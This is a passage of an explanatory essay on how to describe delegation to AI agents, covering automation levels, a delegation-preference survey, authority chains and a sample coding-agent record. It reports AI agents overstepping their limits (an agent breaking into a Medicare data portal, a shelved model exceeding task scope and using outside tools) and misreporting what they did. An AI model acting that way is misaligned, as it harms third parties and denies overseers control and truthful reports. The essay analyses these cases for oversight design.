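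| Endsley | The level is only one factor, alongside others such as the interface. | No. Clear authority doesn't make a confusing screen readable. |
| Kirlik | People adapt to a system in ways that designers need to take into account. | Only a little. Staff can at least compare the statements with what people really do. |

Four statements are therefore a better description than one level, but they are not a design method. An agent's designer also needs to work out what the human and the machine have to learn from each other, and when. The earlier check of responsibility against autonomy covers whether the controller will hear of an error in time, but not what the message should contain.

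No format is likely to let designers calculate how to divide work between humans and automation. Sheridan, who helped create the original ladder, doubted that a science of dividing this work was achievable. In commentary quoted by EE World Online, he expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". His doubts would apply equally to any replacement for the ladder.

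### What people want from an agent

Another way to test whether the quantities belong together is to ask people what they want from an agent. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). Each person rated one task, chosen at random from five, in each of nine areas of life such as travel, personal finance and mental health, for a total of 2,601 ratings.

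For each task, people rated how much of it they would want an AI to do, from none to all. They also rated how much the AI should lead if it worked in a team with a human, how much collaboration the task would need, and how much they trusted an AI agent to do it.

The main analysis used the 2,366 ratings with complete background information, which came from 263 people. It estimated how much more automation people wanted, on a 0-to-4 scale, for each extra point on another question, holding the other answers constant.

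| One point more of | Change in desired automation (*b*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | 0.473 | 0.420 to 0.526 |
| Desired AI leadership | 0.200 | 0.140 to 0.260 |
| Collaboration | 0.012 (*p* = .554) | −0.028 to 0.051 |

People who wanted the AI to lead also wanted it to do more, but their ratings for collaboration made almost no difference to how much they wanted it to do. A second analysis, using all 2,601 ratings, gave the same pattern. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that delegation has several dimensions: how much the AI does, how involved the human remains, how far the AI leads, and who has authority over important actions. They think people often want "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work while a human keeps control of consequential decisions.

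The ratings support only part of this. The result for leadership supports a single scale, because it suggests that two of the quantities tend to rise together. The result for collaboration seems to support the opposite case, but people rated how much collaboration the task *needed* to succeed, not how much they wanted. Someone might think filing taxes with an AI would take a lot of collaboration and wish it didn't.

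None of the rating questions covered who should have the final say. Leadership is a poor substitute for final say, because a builder can lead the work on a house while the owner keeps the right to refuse changes to the plans.

The evidence for bounded autonomy comes mostly from written answers about how people would like the AI to do the task. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". This combination of a high level of automation and limited authority would be hard to place on a simple scale from little AI to a lot.

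Of the 2,156 answers clear enough to classify, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and 25.6% asked for both. The last figure is lower than the roughly 32% (0.662 × 0.480) expected if the two requests were unrelated, although Wheeler and colleagues treat it as a sign that they are compatible. People who wanted the AI to carry out the task were less likely to ask for help as well (53%, compared with 78% of the others), as we would expect if the answers fell on a single scale, but the quarter of answers that asked for both don't fit one.

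The first category also includes requests for the AI to explain, suggest or brainstorm, which ask for help but don't necessarily keep control with the person. Only 8.8% of answers, or about 190, included an explicit right to review, approve, choose or override. The true share of people who want such control may be much higher, since the question didn't ask about it and some may have taken it for granted. The survey can't show how much higher, so the coded answers don't justify the word "often".

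One researcher devised the categories and applied them to every answer, discussing unclear cases with colleagues. A second person working independently might have drawn the line between "help me" and "do it for me" elsewhere. The written question also went only to people who wanted at least a little automation, so the answers leave out those who rejected it. (The paper reports 2,216 written answers, about 30 more than the number of ratings that should have led to the question. The difference is too small to change the overall picture.)

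These are also stated preferences about imaginary agents, and about 88% of respondents called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. People may behave differently once an agent has asked for their approval 50 times in an afternoon. Many Claude Code users, for example, have written rules that approve some commands in advance.

### When one level is enough

A single level is enough for sorting many similar systems if the levels are clearly defined and exceptions are rare or harmless. It misleads when one system does several kinds of work under different permissions, or when readers use it to guess who will be held responsible for a failure. It can also mislead an organisation that treats a higher level as an achievement.

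Four statements also take longer to read than a level. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to take in an agent's level and six minutes to read four statements about it. For 200 agents, the statements add nearly 17 hours of reading, and writing them takes even longer. If they correct the reviewer's false impressions of ten agents, that is about 1.7 hours of extra reading per correction. That time is well spent on an agent that could release nearly $4.5 million in a month, but probably wasted on one that sorts photographs.

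The company could therefore give all 200 agents a level and write full statements only for those that can do serious damage, for instance by spending money or deleting records. It should choose these agents by what they can affect, not by their level, because an agent with a low level can still be harmful.

This advice is based on examples and reasoning, because no published experiment seems to have compared the two formats directly. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run.

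Researchers could write descriptions of 20 systems, ten in which the four quantities rise together and ten in which they don't. They would randomly give each reviewer either a level with its published definition or the four statements. Every reviewer would then answer the same questions, such as whether the agent may spend $20,000 without asking, how long an error could go unnoticed, and who must answer for it. The researchers would record how many answers were right, how long the reviewers took and how confident they were.

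A third group should get an ordinary paragraph the same length as the four statements combined, since any advantage of the statements might otherwise come from the extra words. Reviewers who see only a level will probably do well on the first ten systems. If they also did as well as the others on the second ten, the case for separate statements would be much weaker.

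## Describing delegation to a software agent

The invoice agent is easy to describe because it does the same four subtasks every night, with one payment limit and one connection to the bank. An autopilot is also easy to describe because engineers decide before the flight what it can do. Many software agents are less predictable. If an engineer asks one to "make the payments program faster", she may not know until it has finished which files it changed, which tools it used, or whether it gave part of the work to another agent.

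### Why an agent is harder to describe than an autopilot

An agent may choose its own subtasks. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *goal decomposition*, which turns an objective into smaller goals, from *task formation*, which works out the actions that achieve each goal. In ordinary automation, people do both when they design the workflow, but an agent can do both while it runs. In the paper's progression, a person owns the goal throughout. The agent at first only executes tasks, then also forms them, then divides up the goal, and at the highest levels interprets what the goal means.

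The level of automation is harder to calculate when a software agent creates many of the subtasks, because it is safest to settle the list of subtasks beforehand. An analyst can still fix a coarse list, such as planning, writing, testing, reviewing and releasing, and then use the log to count how many finer tasks the engineer and the agent each created. If the engineer adds two tasks along the way and the agent adds eighteen, the agent created 90% of them. That figure helps to show how much of the work the engineer could have known about when she delegated it.

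Trumpler and colleagues also propose a score for autonomy, based on how agents and users delegate, consult and collaborate on each task. They tried it in a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which each stage of a supply chain orders stock from the stage above it. The link between autonomy and costs was weak. More autonomy helped the stages furthest from the customer and harmed those nearest, so a high score did not indicate good performance, at least in this game.

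Agents also tend to hold broad *credentials*, the passwords, keys and tokens that give a program access to other systems. Unlike an autopilot, many agents can open their user's e-mail. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks, each on its own virtual machine, with e-mail, chat, file storage and unrestricted permission to run commands. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

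Despite all this access, the agents showed little autonomy. They ran around the clock, and the software was supposed to wake them every 30 minutes to look for work, but people started most of their actions. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their users had told them to work alone. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this. A description based only on the agents' access and running hours would have greatly overstated their autonomy.

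Finally, an agent can change even when its user changes nothing. Shapira and colleagues distinguish the *owner*, who sets up an agent and controls its permissions, from the *provider*, the company that supplies the model. The owner influences the agent through instruction files and tools, and the provider through training. A new model from the provider can therefore make an accurate description of the agent out of date. An autopilot's software changes too, but aviation regulators approve the changes first.

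### What three published claims leave open

AI companies often publish figures about how much work their systems do. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The share has probably grown a lot since. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

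| Question | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the work does the machine do? | More than a quarter of new code | 26% of AI research and development, in a leading role | Well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days |
| Who may decide and overrule? | Engineers accept or reject the code. | People supervise. | People direct the work and set research priorities. |
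| How long does it run alone? | Open | Open | Open |
| Who answers for a failure? | Open | Open | Open |

Google's figure covers only the writing of code, which is one part of software work. It also doesn't measure how autonomous the agent is. An engineer who accepts hundreds of short suggestions as she types could produce the same percentage as one who hands a whole feature to a far more autonomous agent in the evening and reviews it the next day.

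"Leads" suggests that Claude chooses many of the subtasks, so Anthropic's figure covers more than typing. The figure also depends on the unit being counted. If Claude led 26 one-day projects and people led 74 twenty-day projects, Claude would have led 26% of the projects but less than 2% of the working days. The amount of supervision is also unclear, since a supervisor might approve every experiment or only read a summary at the end. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so the figure would be too high if those models overrate Claude's part.

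OpenAI's claim is clearest about authority, because the company states that people still set its research priorities. "A few days" refers to a person's working time, and like METR's time horizons it doesn't show how long the agent runs alone. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. The job title "intern" doesn't identify a responsible supervisor, though it might suggest there is one. If a faulty result misleads a research team, the duty to catch it could belong to the person who set the task, the person who checked it or the person who chose the priorities.

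### What an agent may do, can do and does

An agent's *granted authority* is what the people who delegate a task permit it to do. Its *technical access* is what its credentials, tools and network connection make possible. Its *conduct* is what it actually does. A clerk may have a key to the director's office but no permission to read the files inside, and most clerks would leave them alone. Two events in 2026 show why a description of an agent needs all three.

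In June, OpenAI gave an unreleased agent the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the agent accessed no personal health records.

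OpenAI has called the breach unintentional. It could not have authorised the access anyway, because the files belonged to the Australian government. A company can delegate only the authority it has, so permission to "use any source you can find" does not cover other people's private files.

The breach also shows that "time until a human sees an error" depends on which human is meant. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. The agency's staff noticed the e-mail the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the notification. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted that the breach might never have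 come to light without that e-mail. A record should therefore give both the time until the operator knows and the time until the affected party knows.

Kwon answered for the breach at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had learned that it is better to share even partial information. He was accountable after the event, but the company's earlier duty to tell anyone about the breach was much less definite. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the parliament that notification was at their own discretion.

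In November, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for mandatory reporting and a regulator that could penalise AI companies. The police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The lack of an investigation doesn't settle whether the access was lawful.

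The other event involved a model that never reached the public. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests, it also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes reached for outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. (Both articles rely on a report by the Wall Street Journal.)

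| | Medicare portal | GPT-6.1 Astra in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Granted authority | To research medical spending | To do a task within a set scope |
| Technical access | A weakness in the portal put non-public files within reach. | Some outside tools and services were within reach. |
| Conduct | The agent retrieved the non-public data. | The model sometimes went on without permission and used them. |

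The same model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through obstacles. A limit can look like an obstacle to an agent. If the invoice agent is persistent and finds no matching order, it might look for another way to pay. It would be more capable than an agent that stops, and the company would have more reason to restrict it.

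A description of delegation to a software agent should record the authority the agent was granted as well as its technical access. Access limits the damage an agent can do, because an agent that ignores a written rule can still do anything its credentials allow, and it is usually the safest thing to reduce. But useful agents often need more access than any one task requires. An agent that can search the web, for example, can reach millions of sites, and nobody can list in advance everything it might find there. Without a statement of granted authority, reviewers also have no standard for judging the agent's conduct.

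The conduct entry should come from logs that the agent can't edit, because an agent that misreports its actions could leave any problems out of a summary.

### Passing work down a chain

When one agent gives work to another, somebody has to decide what passes along with the task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, define such delegation as a series of decisions that covers authority, responsibility, accountability, roles, boundaries and intent as well as the task itself. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to correct a rounding error in the payments program, and the coding agent uses another agent to write the tests:

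| What passes | From the engineer to the coding agent | From the coding agent to the test-writing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Correct the rounding error. | Write tests for the corrected calculation. |
| Authority | Edit a separate copy of the program. | Read the calculation and create test files. |
| Resources | Up to $10 of computing | Up to $2 of that $10 |
| Permission to delegate | Test-writing only | None |
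| Check on the result | The engineer reads the change. | The coding agent confirms that the tests fail on the old program and pass on the new one. |

Tomašev and colleagues argue that authority should shrink at each step, with an agent passing on only the permissions that the subtask needs, so that a fault at the end of the chain can't spread to everything the first agent could reach. They also want separate rules about which permissions an agent may pass on. An agent may be good at editing code and still be a poor judge of which other agents should have access to it.

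If *A* gives a task to *B*, and *B* gives part of it to *C*, *B* is still responsible to *A* for the whole result. *A* has no agreement with *C* and may not know that *C* exists. If *C*'s mistake harms *A*, *A* makes its claim against *B*, which can in turn make a claim against *C*. Similarly, if a builder hires an electrician, the homeowner's contract is still with the builder. The electrician's duty to the builder doesn't replace the builder's duty to the homeowner.

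Checking follows the same path. *B* checks *C*'s work and sends a signed report to *A*, which must judge both *B*'s own work and how well *B* checks. This spares *A* from inspecting every agent in the chain, but it fails if *B* approves bad work. *A* can reduce that risk by having an outsider certify *B*'s methods or, with less effort, by inspecting a few of *C*'s results itself.

Tomašev and colleagues write as if agents themselves could be accountable and liable. For now, this has to mean the people or companies behind the agents. They propose a *liability firebreak*, a set point in a long chain of delegation where an agent must either accept all liability for what happens further down or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. Accepting liability is worthless to a victim unless some company or insurer will pay. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that whoever takes on a task should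 put down a deposit and lose it if the work fails. This guarantees some money, but $500 won't cover a mistaken $20,000 payment, and a deposit doesn't provide an explanation of what went wrong.

Long chains of delegation also distort instructions. If each handover preserves the meaning of a request 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, five handovers preserve it only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent will carry out any request that breaks no obvious rule, even when it no longer matches what the person wanted. They want agents to question ambiguous requests selectively, to avoid approval fatigue.

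The outsider at the end of a chain has to know whose agent it is dealing with. Shapira and colleagues warn that a displayed name does not prove authority. South and colleagues (2025) propose *authenticated delegation*, which *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) summarises as people granting agents limited permissions and remaining accountable for them. With such a system, a supplier could check that an agent acts for the invoice company before discussing the company's account. This would establish what authority the agent has been granted, but it wouldn't keep the agent within that authority, and it can't protect a system that an agent enters through a flaw.

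The chain of delegation may also start with more than one person. Lee and colleagues assume that the worker who uses an AI system may not have chosen how autonomous it is, and may not be formally responsible for the consequences. They interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. The clinicians made the final decisions themselves and used AI for advice. In finance, software approved or refused loans, and bankers had to explain its decisions to customers. In management, systems scheduled or directed people's work.

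The bankers' position is an authority–responsibility mismatch, which Lee and colleagues call "accountability-authority asymmetry". Sixteen interviews can't show how common it is, and the study's definition of AI includes rule-based software much simpler than a modern agent. But the same mismatch is plausible for coding agents, because an administrator can choose the settings that an engineer then works under. A record that names only "the user" would hide this division, so records should name the person who sets the limits separately from the person who works with the agent.

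### A completed record for a coding agent

Suppose the invoice company also has a coding agent that maintains the program for sending payments to the bank. The agent's record could fit on one page. The figures and version names below are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Maintaining the payments program. Engineers request 250 changes a month, and the agent finishes 210. |
| Subtasks | Engineers choose, review and release the changes. The agent plans the work, writes the code and runs the tests. A second agent writes the tests. |
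| Authority to edit a separate copy and run tests | The agent may act without asking. |
| Authority to add a change to the main program | The agent needs an engineer's approval. |
| Authority to release changes or open payment records | The agent has none. |
| Limits on resources | $10 of computing per change and $200 a night |
| Authority to delegate | The agent may pass test-writing to one named agent, which may not delegate further. |
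| Technical access | The agent's credentials open the program's files and a test system. They also let it delete old versions, which it has no permission to do. The head of IT will remove this access by Friday. |
| Who may change the rules | The head of engineering sets the limits, and the head of IT controls the credentials. The agent can edit neither. The vendor may install a new model only with the head of engineering's consent. |
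| Longest unattended run | Ten hours, from 20:00 to 06:00. The agent stops early if a test fails five times or it reaches a limit. |
| Time until a human sees an error | Up to 13 hours if the engineer who reviews changes at 09:00 notices it. Up to 31 days if only the monthly comparison with bank statements reveals it. |
| Who answers for a faulty change | The engineer who approved it, including any part that the second agent wrote |
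| Who answers for credentials that are too broad | The head of IT |
| Who answers for an untested update | The vendor, up to a limit in its contract |
| Who answers for anything else, including actions beyond the agent's authority | The head of engineering |
| Time for review | At 15 minutes each, 210 changes take 52.5 hours a month. The engineers have 55. |
| Model version | Model 4.2 with instruction file 17. On 200 past tasks, it finished 168 and never went beyond its authority. |

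If the agent writes 90% of the program's new code, the company could truthfully publish that figure, but it would cover only part of the row on subtasks.

The row on technical access is useful because it records a mismatch between access and authority. If the two always match exactly in a record, somebody probably copied one entry into the other without testing the credentials. The row on review time is used to check that the engineers aren't held responsible for more than they are able to do.

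### When the model version changes

Suppose the vendor offers model 4.3. On the same 200 past tasks, it finishes 184 instead of 168, but goes beyond its authority in three. Only the last row of the record has changed so far, yet almost every other row needs review:

| Field | What to review |
|---|---|
| Subtasks and time for review | At the new rate, the agent would finish 230 of the 250 changes. They need 57.5 hours of review, 2.5 more than the engineers have. |
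| Authority | The three cases may call for narrower limits or more approvals. |
| Authority to delegate | The new model may give the test-writing agent different instructions, so someone should check the tests. |
| Technical access | The new model may try things that the old one never did. The unneeded power to delete old versions should go before the update. |
| Who may change the rules | The people stay the same, but the update may have reset some of their settings. |
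| Longest unattended run | The limit is still ten hours, but an agent that gets stuck less often may reach it on more nights. |
| Time until a human sees an error | The reading times stay the same. Reviewers may miss more errors if they hurry or if the new model's mistakes look more convincing. |
| Who answers for which failure | The engineers agreed to answer for about 210 reviewed changes a month, and the head of engineering for a model with no known breaches of its authority. Both need to agree again. |

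The three breaches in 200 tasks, a rate of 1.5%, don't prove that model 4.3 is worse than model 4.2 at staying within its authority. If model 4.2 had the same true rate, it would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of no breaches in 200 tasks. At that rate, the company should expect about four breaches a month in 250 tasks. More tests could show whether the models really differ. But the company already knows that model 4.3 can go beyond its authority, so it should look at what happened in the three cases before it installs the update, because an unnecessary edit to the test system matters much less than an attempt to open payment records.

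The shortage of review time is easier to fix. The company can add 2.5 hours of review a month or cap the agent at 220 finished changes, the most the engineers can review in 55 hours.
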